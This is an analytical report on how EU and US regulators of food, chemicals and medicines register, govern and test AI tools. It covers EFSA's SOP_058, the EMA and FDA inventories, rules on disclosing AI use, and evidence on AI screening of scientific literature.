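Since 2025 the medicines network has published a yearly report on AI in its field, covering what companies propose and what regulators use. The first, EMA's *2024 AI Observatory report* (2025), is a short summary. Its annex, EMA's *2024 AI Observatory* (2025), gives the details and lists 27 tools, 13 at EMA and 14 at national agencies.

The annex shows that AI had only a limited role in scientific work by the end of 2024. Five of EMA's eight general tools were in production, doing jobs such as reading invoices, filling in templates and comparing package leaflets. Another five tools came from EMA's Health Data Lab and dealt with side effects. Four were pilots, including ERATO, which uses generative AI to screen the scientific literature for safety signals. EMA describes the fifth, which finds case reports in the literature, only as "being maintained".

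Sweden's agency was further ahead, with four tools in production. One, PhaVAI, picks out reports of side effects that assessors are likely to upgrade from non-serious to serious, so that they can read those first. Another compares the appearance of drug packages to reduce mix-ups. Denmark's agency listed a system for analysing national health records, initially for Covid-19 vaccines. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut listed three projects, including one that extracts medical information for drug safety work and one that detects viral contamination in blood plasma. Finland's agency described a search tool that returns links with each answer, so that staff rely on the documents rather than the model's wording.

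For the ten national tools outside Sweden, the status column contains only the agency's name, so a reader cannot tell whether the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's plasma project was an idea, a prototype or a routine check. The annex also gives no error rates or numbers of users. It omits Scientific Explorer, though EMA launched the tool in March 2024 and the accompanying report describes it at length. Since EMA's own list can omit its flagship tool, a tool's absence from such a list is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

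The second report, published in May 2026, is longer but less specific about the regulators' own tools. EMA describes Scientific Explorer and the Swedish toolbox, which Sweden shares with the network. In 2025 Sweden added REGULUS, a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions, and SCHEMA, which maps molecules by structure. SCHEMA can support hazard identification by helping assessors use safety data on known molecules to predict what harm similar new ones might do, a method called read-across.

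The 2025 report describes other tools only by category, such as writing support, literature screening for side effects and detection of confidential information. It does not say what happened to ERATO, which EMA had aimed to deploy in early 2025. The network now has a catalogue of its tools, but it is for regulators. The report's annexes cover guidance, applicants' projects and EU-funded research, not the network's tools. EMA therefore published less detail about individual tools in a year when it reported that use had grown.

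According to the report, EMA and the national agencies identified 61 AI use cases in 2025. These came from workshops on what staff needed and on "existing or potential solutions", so they include tools that staff want as well as tools that already exist. The network plans to support many of the use cases with a shared collection of tested prompts for drafting, summarising and quality checks. EMA also acknowledges that EU-funded research has paid little attention to validating and auditing AI tools for regulatory assessment.

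The sources give different dates for Scientific Explorer's extension to assessment reports. The 2025 report dates it to 2025, but the workplan of February 2026 still listed it as due that quarter, and the update log on EMA's web page *Artificial intelligence* records it on 3 March 2026. The documents evidently use "rolled out" in different senses. Perhaps developers finished the extension in 2025 and users got it later.

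### WILEE and the FDA's food programme

The FDA uses AI at an earlier stage than EFSA's screening tools do, when it decides which chemicals to assess. Many additives have been on the US market for decades without being reassessed. On 12 May 2026 the agency finalised a process for reassessing them and began with butylated hydroxytoluene (BHT), a preservative for fats and oils, and azodicarbonamide, a dough conditioner. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Finalizes Systematic Post-Market Food Chemical Review Process* (2026), a platform called the Warp Intelligent Learning EnginE (WILEE) looks for signs of safety problems in scientific papers, databases, the press, the web, and material from trade groups and foreign regulators.

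*Warp Intelligent Learning Engine (WILEE)*, an FDA presentation by Kwegyir-Afful (2023), outlines two of the system's modules. The first cleans data on food products, matches ingredients against a dictionary, identifies hazards and ranks the risks, using product type and estimates of sales and exposure. The second extracts matching passages from text, predicts which documents are relevant and puts the results into a searchable knowledge base. WILEE thus combines a classifier with a rough, automated version of the first steps of a risk assessment.

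According to the FDA, its scientific staff then review each signal and decide whether it needs urgent action, a full assessment or further monitoring. They use a separate prioritisation tool to rank the chemicals that are ready for assessment, based on factors such as toxicity and changes in exposure. The agency stresses that this ranking does not determine whether a chemical is safe. FDA scientists carry out the assessment, and the public can comment on a preliminary version.

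The FDA developed the prioritisation tool with public input and had outside experts review it. Its public account of the process mentions no such review of WILEE, the AI that finds the signals. Staff can triage only the signals that reach them, and the later steps contain no record of any that WILEE misses. An adverse finding by a body such as EFSA can also start an assessment immediately, and the FDA plans to let the public nominate chemicals. Like BfR's warning about heated sucralose, these routes give assessors a second chance to notice a problem.

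False alarms can also harm companies. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Expands Oversight with Launch of Post-Market Chemical Assessment Program* (2026), a law firm's advice to food companies, warns that a place on the FDA's annual list can bring lawsuits, pressure from retailers and demands for new recipes before the agency has reached any conclusion. Staff triage should filter out most weak signals before a chemical is listed. Outsiders can't tell how much filtering goes on unless the FDA publishes how many signals WILEE raises and how many of them staff reject.

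The food programme also uses AI to help decide what to inspect. In slides for the US National Academies, the FDA says it has deployed machine-learning models to help target foods and supply chains likely to break the rules on microbes and chemicals. It says the models enhance its existing risk-based targeting rather than replace it. Unlike WILEE, which affects which substances scientists study, these models affect which shipments inspectors sample.

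### The US inventories

A 2020 executive order and the Advancing American AI Act require US agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, which they publish under rules from the White House budget office. The FDA's entries appear in the inventory of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), whose website has one for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025. The FDA's number of use cases rose by 148% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, in Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. Some of that growth may come from offices reporting tools they already had.

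Two entries from the medicines side of the FDA show what information the forms collect. HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support* concerns field alert reports, which manufacturers submit when they find quality problems in medicines already on sale. The entry gives enough detail to understand what the tool does: a purpose (helping reviewers by summarising risks), an output (a machine-learning classification of each report's risk) and a role for people (a "human-in-the-loop").

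The second, HHS's *Four Part Harmony Identification*, concerns the wording of deficiency letters, in which the FDA tells companies what is wrong with an application. It gives a start date of September 2023, a stage (acquisition or development) and a classification as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. The field for the system's outputs instead lists a benefit, that it will reduce the time needed to find problems with the language. It does not specify whether the tool flags sentences, scores letters or rewrites them.

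The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assesses pesticides and industrial chemicals, defines a use case in its *AI Use Case Inventory* as any specific scenario in which it designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) describes how the agency compiles the inventory. Each year EPA reminds staff about a reporting form, and those who work with AI fill it in. A subcommittee checks the results against EPA's registries, interviews people where needed and draws on purchasing and software development records. EPA then publishes the part of the inventory that federal rules require.

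Maslin, EPA's chief AI officer, counted 18 public use cases as of August 2024. One bears directly on risk assessment. It uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict how people come into contact with pollutants. The 2025 inventory is much longer, with numbering that runs to 82, although some entries are not public, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The numbering seems to include pilots, plans and retired tools, and the analysis concludes that adoption is "much more aspirational than real".

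Two EPA entries in that analysis resemble EFSA's plans. EPA has deployed machine learning to rank scientific papers for the review of national air quality standards. It is also preparing a tool to extract data from pesticide registration documents so that staff can compare submissions. On its risk assessment website, EPA says it already uses software with AI methods to screen literature and extract data for chemical assessments.

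EPA classifies neither of these two entries as high-impact, the federal category that brings stricter controls. Its only deployed high-impact use helps choose which hazardous waste producers to inspect. The agency explains its reasoning most clearly for a pilot that summarises public comments and drafts replies, whose output it says is not the "principal basis" for a decision. That reasoning could also apply to a program that ranks papers, since scientists still read them and officials still set the standard. But scientists may never see a paper that is ranked too low. A test based on how close a tool is to the final decision will tend to miss the tools that select the evidence, which are among the most important in risk assessment.

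EPA's internal AI inventory covers more than its public one. E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* reports that the internal inventory includes plans for an "AI Chemist Assistant", which would search EPA's repositories for information on a chemical and its close relatives and could save hundreds of staff hours per review. EHN's *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews* says the internal inventory lists over 100 projects and that EPA policy requires people to verify all AI-generated conclusions. The totals of 18, 82 and over 100 come from different lists and possibly different definitions, so they do not measure growth.

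### What an inventory can prove

An inventory entry is good evidence that an agency has acknowledged a use. It records the purpose, stage and often the risk class as of a known date, which gives a company, journalist or court something specific to ask about. Successive versions can show that a pilot became routine or disappeared without notice. Agencies have little reason to invent entries, although they may have some reason to make a modest tool sound ambitious.

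The inventories rely on self-reporting, so they may omit uses of AI that staff didn't recognise as such or didn't report. EPA's checks against purchasing records should catch software that an office bought for a particular job. They are less likely to catch a toxicologist who pastes a study into EPA's general staff chatbot and asks for a summary. The inventory may list the chatbot only once, however many different tasks people use it for. The same problem applies to Elsa, the FDA's general assistant.

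Like EFSA's agency-wide summary of its pilots, a list of AI tools cannot show whether AI affected a given conclusion. That information would have to appear in the assessment itself, as the search terms and study ratings do in EFSA's sucralose opinion.

The table brings together the uses closest to scientific assessment. A dash means that the documents described above give no target for that task.

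| Agency | Task | Kind of AI | Stage | Published target | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA | Various, including scientific tasks | LLMs and other AI | Pilots in 2025 | AI systems for scientific tasks in 2026 | No, internal |
| EMA | Finding precedents (Scientific Explorer) | LLM extraction and search | Routine since 2024 | Further extension in Q2 2027 | No, yearly report and internal catalogue |
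| EMA | Screening literature for safety signals (ERATO) | Generative AI | Pilot in 2024 | Deployment in early 2025 | As above |
| Swedish Medical Products Agency | Sorting side-effect reports (PhaVAI) | AI model, type not given | Routine | — | Listed in EMA's 2024 annex |
| Paul-Ehrlich-Institut | Extracting drug safety information | LLM | Not given | — | Listed in EMA's 2024 annex |
| FDA, food | Finding signals about chemicals (WILEE) | Text extraction and relevance prediction | In use | — | Yes, through HHS |
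| FDA, food | Targeting foods for checks | Machine learning | Routine | — | Yes, through HHS |
| EPA | Ranking studies for air quality standards | Machine learning | Routine | — | Yes, in part |
| EPA | Extracting data from pesticide documents | AI, type not given | Before deployment | — | Yes, in part |
| EPA | Finding data on similar chemicals (AI Chemist Assistant) | AI assistant | Planned | — | Reported from the internal list |

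## Written rules on responsibility for AI-assisted conclusions

EFSA keeps its AI register internal but has published SOP_058, the procedure that governs what goes into it. SOP_058 took effect on 11 March 2026. It specifies precisely who owns a tool but barely addresses who answers for an opinion that relies on one. Other agencies, lawmakers and research organisations have also written rules, but few of these would let an outsider find out that AI had helped with a particular conclusion.

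### Registering a tool at EFSA

EFSA requires a tool to be registered if it serves a specific goal in one of the agency's processes, EFSA pays for it, and EFSA makes it available to staff. Suppose a unit wants an LLM to read rat toxicity studies and fill in a table of doses, group sizes and body weights. EFSA would buy the licence and staff would use the tool, so the unit would have to register it.

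The staff member who proposes the tool first checks the register. If the same use is already listed, no new registration is necessary. A known tool counts as new when it is used in another process or when the system itself changes. The unit therefore cannot rely on an existing entry for an LLM that summarises minutes if it wants to use the LLM in a different process. The unit should also start the procedure again when the model has a new version, which requires somebody to notice the change.

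The proposer then fills in a form, which creates a row in the register with the status "active", and presents the idea to the AI & Innovation Board. The Board meets every two weeks and can also decide in writing. The proposer suggests a risk tier from the EU's AI Act (high, limited or minimal), and the Board confirms or changes it. The Board also advises on the choice of technology. The extraction tool would probably count as minimal risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include scientific assessment. The tier depends on the tool's legal category, so it is a poor measure of the harm a misread dose could do.

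The Board is also meant to encourage the use of AI. *Update on Advisory Group on Data* (Jozwiak, 2025) lists fostering an innovation culture among the Board's functions, along with monitoring pilots and maintaining the register. EFSA (2025) describes the Board as the entry point for staff who want to explore AI. A separate body, the AI Ethics & Data Protection Compliance Function, provides a more detached check.

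After the Board gives its advice, the compliance function collects information from the proposer in a risk log. For the extraction tool, the log might include the risk that the model can confuse milligrams per kilogram of feed with milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In rats, that mistake changes a dose by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The compliance function has 15 working days to finish its review, which can end in four ways.

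| Outcome | How it might apply to the extraction tool |
|---|---|
| Favourable advice, with mitigating actions if needed | The unit may go ahead if a second person checks every extracted dose |
| Preliminary favourable advice | The tool is still a prototype, and the compliance function wants to see it again later |
| Further assessment pending | The tool will also read human studies, so the process owner must arrange a data protection impact assessment |
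| Unfavourable advice | The supplier would store companies' confidential studies on its own servers |

If the unit has just missed a Board meeting, it waits up to ten working days for the next one. The register manager then has two days to record the Board's advice, and the review takes up to 15. Together these steps can take 27 working days, or between five and six weeks, if the form comes back promptly and nobody asks for clarification. A process owner, here perhaps the manager for literature reviews, then agrees to manage the risks from then on, and the register manager changes the tool's status to "live".

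None of these steps requires anyone to measure the tool's accuracy. The Board might ask for a test when it advises on the technology, and the compliance function might demand one as a mitigating action. But EFSA defines the compliance review as an analysis of "legal and ethical risks" and sets no error rate at which it would reject a tool. A tool that gets one dose in twenty wrong could satisfy every written condition in SOP_058. EMA compared Scientific Explorer's extracts with extracts that staff had made by hand, and EFSA may well run such tests too.

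### Whether unfavourable advice stops a tool

Near the beginning of the procedure, EFSA states that a use case counts as validated only if the Board endorses it, the compliance function reviews the risk log "positively", and the process owner accepts the risks. On this reading, unfavourable advice blocks the tool.

The checks just before live use are looser. If the tool needs a change to EFSA's IT systems, a change manager checks for an entry in the register, a risk log that the compliance function has "reviewed", and a named process owner who accepts the risks. If the process owner puts the tool into use directly, the register manager makes nearly the same checks. Neither has to confirm that the Board endorsed the tool or that the advice was favourable, and a risk log counts as reviewed even if the advice was unfavourable.

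EFSA's division of roles adds to the doubt. The Board and the compliance function are "consulted" in the evaluation step. Under EFSA's definitions, the people carrying out a task must pass relevant feedback from those they consult to the decision-maker, but they do not have to follow it. An annex, however, makes the compliance function both responsible and accountable for review and risk tiering. The procedure names no one to settle a dispute between that function and a process owner.

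EFSA almost certainly intends unfavourable advice to prevent a tool from being used. A process owner who went ahead anyway would be named in the register beside the negative review, which is a strong deterrent. But the checks require only that the tool be reviewed. Changing "reviewed" to "reviewed favourably" would fix most of the problem.

### Owners of tools and authors of opinions

Suppose the extraction tool is in use and enters a dose of 550 mg where a rat study reports 55 mg. The staff member who checks the table misses the error, and a panel sets a safe intake ten times too high. The process owner has to explain why the agreed controls failed, and the panel has to answer for the opinion.

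SOP_058 does not require the process owner to tell a panel that AI filled in a table, or require the opinion to mention it. All staff can see the register on the intranet, and managers and internal boards receive periodic reports. EFSA does not name the panels, which consist largely of outside experts, among the recipients. A panel could therefore have to defend a table without knowing how EFSA produced it.

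To keep its promise of traceable AI-driven decisions, EFSA would need to record which AI tool and version it used for each published opinion, and what checks were made. The register has one row per use case, and a single use case may cover hundreds of opinions.

### Chatbots outside the register

If a panel member pastes a study into a free chatbot at home and asks for a summary, EFSA has neither paid for the tool nor provided it. Two of the three conditions are not met, so nobody has to register this use. A contractor's use may also not require registration. EFSA lists grants and procurement among the events that can trigger registration, but a contractor might screen papers with its own software and deliver only the results, so EFSA staff would never receive the tool.

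EFSA may deal with such cases in its AI Code of Conduct. SOP_058 lists the Code as a related document but does not reproduce, summarise or link to it, although it links to several other procedures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from SOP_058 whether the Code binds panel members, requires them to disclose AI use or provides for any penalty.

EFSA has published more about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the general assistant it provides to staff. In its data protection record, EFSA (2026) allows staff to use Copilot for summarising, drafting, research support and data analysis, as long as the use is not high-risk under the AI Act. It has prohibited some uses but does not name them in the record. All users must complete training, and they must review output before sharing or publishing it. EFSA says Copilot does not replace human judgement, and the agency rules out decisions based solely on automated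 processing.

The record first lists "experts" among Copilot's users, but the only experts in a later list are those seconded from national authorities, so it is unclear whether panel members have access. Members without access have more reason to use a private chatbot.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the use of online generative artificial intelligence tools* apply to its staff, seconded national experts and contractors. According to the Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence: Good for speeches in the EU but not for legal conclusions*, the guidelines forbid staff to enter non-public information into public chatbots, copy a model's output directly into public documents, or rely on public chatbots for critical and time-sensitive work. Under rules like these, an EFSA expert could not paste a company's unpublished toxicity study into a free chatbot. The Commission revised the guidelines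 in July 2025.

The closest precedent for outside experts comes from research grants. *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more accountability when experts use AI to evaluate projects. A company had complained that the reviewers of its failed application had delegated the work to AI. Some reviewers acknowledged using AI, but only for ancillary tasks, according to the summary on the Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* page. Anjinho found insufficient grounds to pursue the company's case and examined the rules instead.

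The Commission has since specified that evaluators may use third-party AI only for ancillary tasks and must document its use. They hand over the documentation only if somebody complains, which Anjinho called "not optimal", suggesting that they provide it proactively. An applicant who doesn't know that a reviewer used AI has no reason to complain. In *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, Anjinho also asked whether experts' contracts should explicitly cover free chatbots. EFSA could ask the same question about its panels. Experts already declare their financial interests every year, so declaring AI use for each opinion would be a small addition.

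### Rules for medicines companies and their regulators

EMA has written one set of rules for companies and another for regulators' staff. Its reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle, adopted in September 2024, makes companies responsible for ensuring that their models and data are fit for purpose. If a model could put patients at high risk or strongly influence a regulatory decision, EMA may ask for its architecture, development logs and training data. Companies that use AI to draft product information must make sure the text is correct before they submit it.

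The rules for staff are milder. *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024), from EMA and its national partners, tells staff to review all LLM output for truth, reliability and fairness, and to review it more closely when more is at stake. Its practical advice includes asking the model to quote exact sentences from a document, so that staff can look them up, and watching for hidden text in copied documents, because it can change how the model behaves. The warning about hidden text is sensible, since agencies read files from companies that have a lot of money at stake. The advice to ask the model to confirm its own answer is less convincing, since a model that has misread a study may misread it again.

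Under the principles, staff should "consider disclosing" when a text is mostly the work of an LLM. A factsheet on the same principles, EMA (2024), is firmer and tells staff to disclose it. Both thresholds are easy to stay below, because the principles also recommend redrafting new information to avoid plagiarism. An assessor who does this ends up with a text mostly in their own words, even if every fact in it came from the model. Rephrasing does not correct factual errors, such as a wrong group size.

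EMA asks staff to report severe errors to the appropriate team but names no penalty for failing to check. It asks each agency only to "consider" setting up governance for LLMs. EMA can ask a company for the training data of a model behind its dossier, but the principles do not ask an assessor who summarises that dossier with an LLM to keep any record. The difference is understandable, since the assessor has nothing to sell and colleagues review the work, but those colleagues can hardly allow for an LLM's typical errors if they do not know one was used.

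In January 2026 EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. Under five of them, developers should design AI around people, match their checks to the risk, follow relevant standards, define the context of use and involve experts from several disciplines. The other five cover data governance and documentation, model development, performance testing, monitoring over the system's lifetime, and clear information for users. The principles are not binding and do not assign responsibility for failures. They will mainly help companies that apply to both agencies and want to document a model only once.

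### US agencies and the authors of systematic reviews

The White House budget office sent memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, have someone independent review it, train the operators, monitor the results and provide for human oversight and appeals. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers but must report them to the budget office.

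An order to stop using a tool is a clearer sanction than anything in SOP_058, but it applies to the tool, not to a person. It also depends on whether the agency classifies the tool as high-impact. The "principal basis" argument that EPA used for its public comments pilot could also keep an LLM that extracts toxicity data out of that category.

Organisations that publish systematic reviews have gone further on disclosure. In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane (best known for its reviews of medical treatments), the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence backed the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and must be able to show that AI does not undermine the review's rigour. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which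 would include a program that decides which abstracts are relevant.

EFSA's authorship rules also make people accountable for the finished work, but SOP_058 has no equivalent to the duty to report AI use. If EFSA adopted one, the methods section of an opinion would name the extraction tool and its version and explain how staff checked the table. This would take only a few lines and also inform the panel.

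### The AI Act's high-risk list

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the extraction tool, that would mean a toxicologist with time to check the original papers and the authority to reject the table. Experiments are still needed to show whether people working under these conditions catch the errors.

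In any case, Article 14 probably does not apply to such a tool. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* explains that the Act has an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. The list does not include the scientific assessment of food, chemicals or medicines. The Act also treats some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk, but a program that reads toxicity studies is not part of such a product. Even a listed use can be exempt if it is a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one and does not materially influence the outcome.

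One of EFSA's planned tools might be on the list. The section on employment covers software for recruiting and selecting people, and EFSA's 2022 roadmap includes a tool for selecting experts. Whether a seat on a panel counts as employment is debatable, though the section also covers access to self-employment. If the tool is covered, EFSA might have to meet strict oversight rules for it but not for software that chooses which studies the experts read.

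The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them for listed uses until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even before that delay, the European Ombudsman noted that the requirements would in principle apply to the EU administration only from 2030.

In response to these gaps, the Ombudsman argues that much of the AI Act restates older duties. Under the principles of good administration, EU bodies must already rely on complete and accurate evidence, give reasons and take full responsibility for their decisions, whatever software they use. Staff "cannot merely rubberstamp" a system's proposals. The Ombudsman wants the legal checks on new systems to cover these principles too, and EFSA's compliance function could check them within its existing review.

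The Ombudsman also concedes that human overseers cannot be expected to repeat all of a system's reasoning, because that would eliminate the efficiency gain. An agency using an extraction tool has to decide which figures to check. A rule might require staff to check every dose that affects the reference point and a sample of the other figures. SOP_058 leaves such choices to the internal risk log.

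Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if people have reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. An EFSA opinion that a panel has read and adopted appears to meet both conditions, so an LLM could draft much of it without triggering the duty. The EU's AI Office published a code on the article's transparency duties in June 2026, according to the law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

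### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies handle personal data and also enforces the AI Act against them. It can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches of the Act. It has also issued guidance on managing AI risks from a system's conception to its retirement. BABL AI's *EU Watchdog Issues Comprehensive Guidance to Curb AI Risks Across Institutions* reports that the EDPS warns against opaque "black boxes" and stresses that EU bodies must be able to demonstrate accountability. EFSA designed its register partly so that it could give the EDPS an overview of its AI on request.

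The EDPS is the only outside authority with a formal place in EFSA's procedure, but its powers cover only personal data, which excludes measurements such as the body weights of rats. It could act if the extraction tool exposed the health records of volunteers in a sweetener trial, but not if the tool misread the doses in that trial, because it has no mandate to correct scientific errors in an opinion on sweeteners.

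The table compares the rules. The last column gives only formal consequences and leaves out harm to a career or reputation.

| Rules | Who is responsible for what | To whom | Record | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA's SOP_058 | Process owner, for a tool's continuing risks | EFSA's management | Internal register and risk log | No live use without a reviewed log and an owner |
| Commission rules for grant evaluators | Expert, for keeping AI to ancillary tasks | The funding body | Expert's own documentation, on request after a complaint | None specified |
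| EMA reflection paper | Company, for its models and data | Medicines regulators | Technical documentation | Possible refusal of the application |
| EMA principles for staff | User, for checking output | Own agency | None required | None |
| EMA–FDA principles | Developers, for good practice | Not specified | Documentation of data and methods | None |
| M-25-21 | Agency, for high-impact AI | White House budget office | Impact assessment and inventory | Agency must stop using the system |
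| RAISE position statement | Authors, for the whole review | Editors and readers | Statement in the review | Editors can reject the review |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer for the design, user organisation for oversight | For EU bodies, the EDPS | Technical documentation and logs | Fines |

### What a court could find out

A company that loses an authorisation because of an EFSA opinion normally challenges the Commission's decision, not the opinion. When pesticide makers challenged an EFSA report directly, in *FMC Chemical v EFSA* (2008), the EU's lower court dismissed the case because the report was only a preparatory step. Judges can still examine the science behind a decision. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the same court said it would check whether a scientific committee had worked properly and whether its opinion was consistent and explained how the findings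 led to the conclusion, but would not redo the science.

Judges are unlikely to raise the use of AI themselves, so the company has to find out about it first. It can read the opinion, but no rule described above obliges EFSA to mention AI there. It can also request documents under the EU's access law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law*, an institution may take up to six weeks to reply and six more if the requester appeals, and some institutions miss these deadlines by months or years. A company has two months and ten days to bring an action for annulment, so it may have to sue before it gets the documents and add the argument about AI later, which the court's rules allow when new facts emerge during the case.

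The court can order EFSA to produce documents. The register entry and risk log would show which tools were available for the task, but not what a model did for a particular opinion. For Copilot, the best evidence would be the prompts and answers, which EFSA lets users delete at any time. After that, only output pasted into a document remains, and it looks like any other text.

People have sometimes discovered AI use by accident. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found a link generated by ChatGPT in one of the Commission's replies to a request for documents. The Commission answered that it had clear guidelines for staff and its own GPT tool. If an AI tool misread a dose in a table, the error would not reveal that AI had been used.

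No rule forbids EFSA from using AI, so to win the case the company would have to connect that use to a legal fault. It could argue that EFSA breached the EU doctrine on delegation, which the European Ombudsman discusses. Under that doctrine, institutions may delegate clearly defined technical tasks that they can review strictly, but not decisions that involve wide discretion. Copying doses into a table seems to be a task EFSA could delegate, while deciding which of two conflicting studies deserves more weight probably is not. Abstract screening is harder to classify because each decision is small and technical, but together the decisions determine what the panel reads.

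Procedural mistakes can be enough to overturn a decision. In *D & A Pharma* (2024), the EU's highest court annulled the refusal of a medicine because of how EMA chose the experts it consulted. A company might argue by analogy that a panel had not really examined the evidence if it relied on a table without knowing that an AI model had produced it. No EU court appears to have ruled on that argument.

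The most promising claim would be that an assessment missed evidence. If the sucralose assessment had missed the Hellwig paper, a challenger could point to the gap whether a person or a program had left the paper out. A list of every excluded study, with the reason for each exclusion, would therefore help a court more than a general statement that EFSA had used AI. Compiling the list would also force EFSA to find out whether its software can produce a reason that a judge would accept.

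## Controlled tests of AI that finds and reads studies

The two kinds of AI that can screen studies are classifiers and LLMs. If a court asked why a study was left out, an agency that used a classifier could point only to a low score, while one that used an LLM could point to the criterion that the study failed. EFSA has tested classifiers on its own literature searches since at least 2019. Most of the evidence on LLMs comes from medicine.

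### How screening software works

A classifier trained on a first batch of labelled abstracts can rank the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers label the abstracts at the top of the list, and the program retrains on the larger set and updates the ranking. Relevant studies turn up often in the early rounds and rarely later, so the team needs a stopping rule to decide when the remaining abstracts are not worth reading.

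A simple rule is to stop screening after, say, 200 irrelevant abstracts in a row. Another is to stop after finding a chosen share of the relevant studies. DistillerSR, a commercial program, makes this possible by predicting the total number of relevant studies from the screening so far, as *Learning on the job* explains. DistillerSR is EFSA's main platform for systematic reviews, according to EU Academy's online course *Artificial intelligence features of DistillerSR*.

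A review for a Canadian health task force, *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, used a rule of this kind. One reviewer screened the abstracts and another checked every exclusion until the program predicted that they had found over 95% of the relevant studies, which happened about halfway through. The program then replaced the second reviewer for 2,574 records. The team checked 20% of these and found no errors. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because if the program had made 13 mistakes, a random 20% sample would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

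The 95% was also the program's own estimate. If reviewers have not yet labelled any studies of a certain kind, the program will probably rank such studies low and leave them out of its prediction, so the team may stop too early. Reading a random sample of the discarded abstracts is a better check because it does not depend on the ranking.

An LLM doesn't need a batch of labelled abstracts. Staff write down the inclusion criteria, for example that a study must have fed sucralose to rats or mice for at least 90 days, and the model applies them to each abstract. It can also give an answer for each criterion, which makes its decisions easier to audit, although the stated reason may not be what produced the decision. The wording of the criteria matters more for an LLM than for a classifier, because an LLM has only the text, while a classifier learns from labels that reflect reviewers' unwritten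 sense of what "relevant to safety" means. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), an analysis of errors in six studies, found that results were sensitive to the prompt and warned against using criteria that nobody had refined for the model.

### Work saved and studies missed

Researchers often measure the benefit of a ranking as work saved over sampling (WSS), which compares it with reading the abstracts in random order:

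WSS = share of abstracts left unread − share of relevant studies missed

Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, 200 of them relevant. The team reads the 4,000 that the AI ranks highest, finds 190 relevant ones and stops. Sensitivity, the share of relevant studies found, is 95%. The team has left 60% of the abstracts unread and missed 5% of the relevant studies, so work saved over sampling (WSS) is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. If the abstracts had been in random order, the team would have had to read about 9,500 to find 190 relevant ones. The ranking therefore saved it from reading about 5,500 abstracts, or 55% of the 10,000.

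The team has also missed ten studies, and which ones they are matters more than how many. If they are small rat studies that agree with thirty others, the conclusion will stay the same. But missing the two-year rat study or the Hellwig paper could have changed the sucralose opinion while barely lowering sensitivity.

The misses are also unlikely to be random. A classifier finds studies that resemble those already labelled as relevant. If most of those are feeding studies in rats, a chemistry paper about what happens to a sweetener in an oven shares few words with them and may rank low. The unusual study is the easiest to miss, and it may also be the one that contains information new to the assessors.

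### EFSA's tests

EFSA's qualified presumption of safety (QPS) list covers bacteria, yeasts and other organisms that the agency presumes safe in food and feed, subject to conditions. Every six months, EFSA searches the literature for reasons to remove a species. These searches suit a classifier well because the question stays the same and the number of labelled papers keeps growing.

For the 2019 edition of its *Update of the list of QPS‐recommended biological agents*, EFSA trained a classifier in DistillerSR on two reviewers' decisions, made between June 2016 and December 2017, about which papers were relevant. If the reviewers disagreed about a paper, it counted as relevant. EFSA then ran the classifier on papers from the first half of 2018 and compared the results with the reviewers' decisions. For *Bacillus* bacteria, the classifier kept 100% of the relevant papers (sensitivity) and rejected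 about 82% of the irrelevant ones (specificity). For yeasts, it kept about 88% of the relevant papers and rejected about 80% of the irrelevant ones.

*Experiences in implementation of new digital solutions in the regulatory domain*, a presentation by EFSA staff member Cavalli (2020), gives the counts for yeasts. The program kept 31 of the 35 papers that the reviewers had kept, and 238 that they had rejected. By the formula above, its WSS was 0.66, which is better than in the example of 10,000 abstracts even though it missed more than twice as large a share of the relevant papers.

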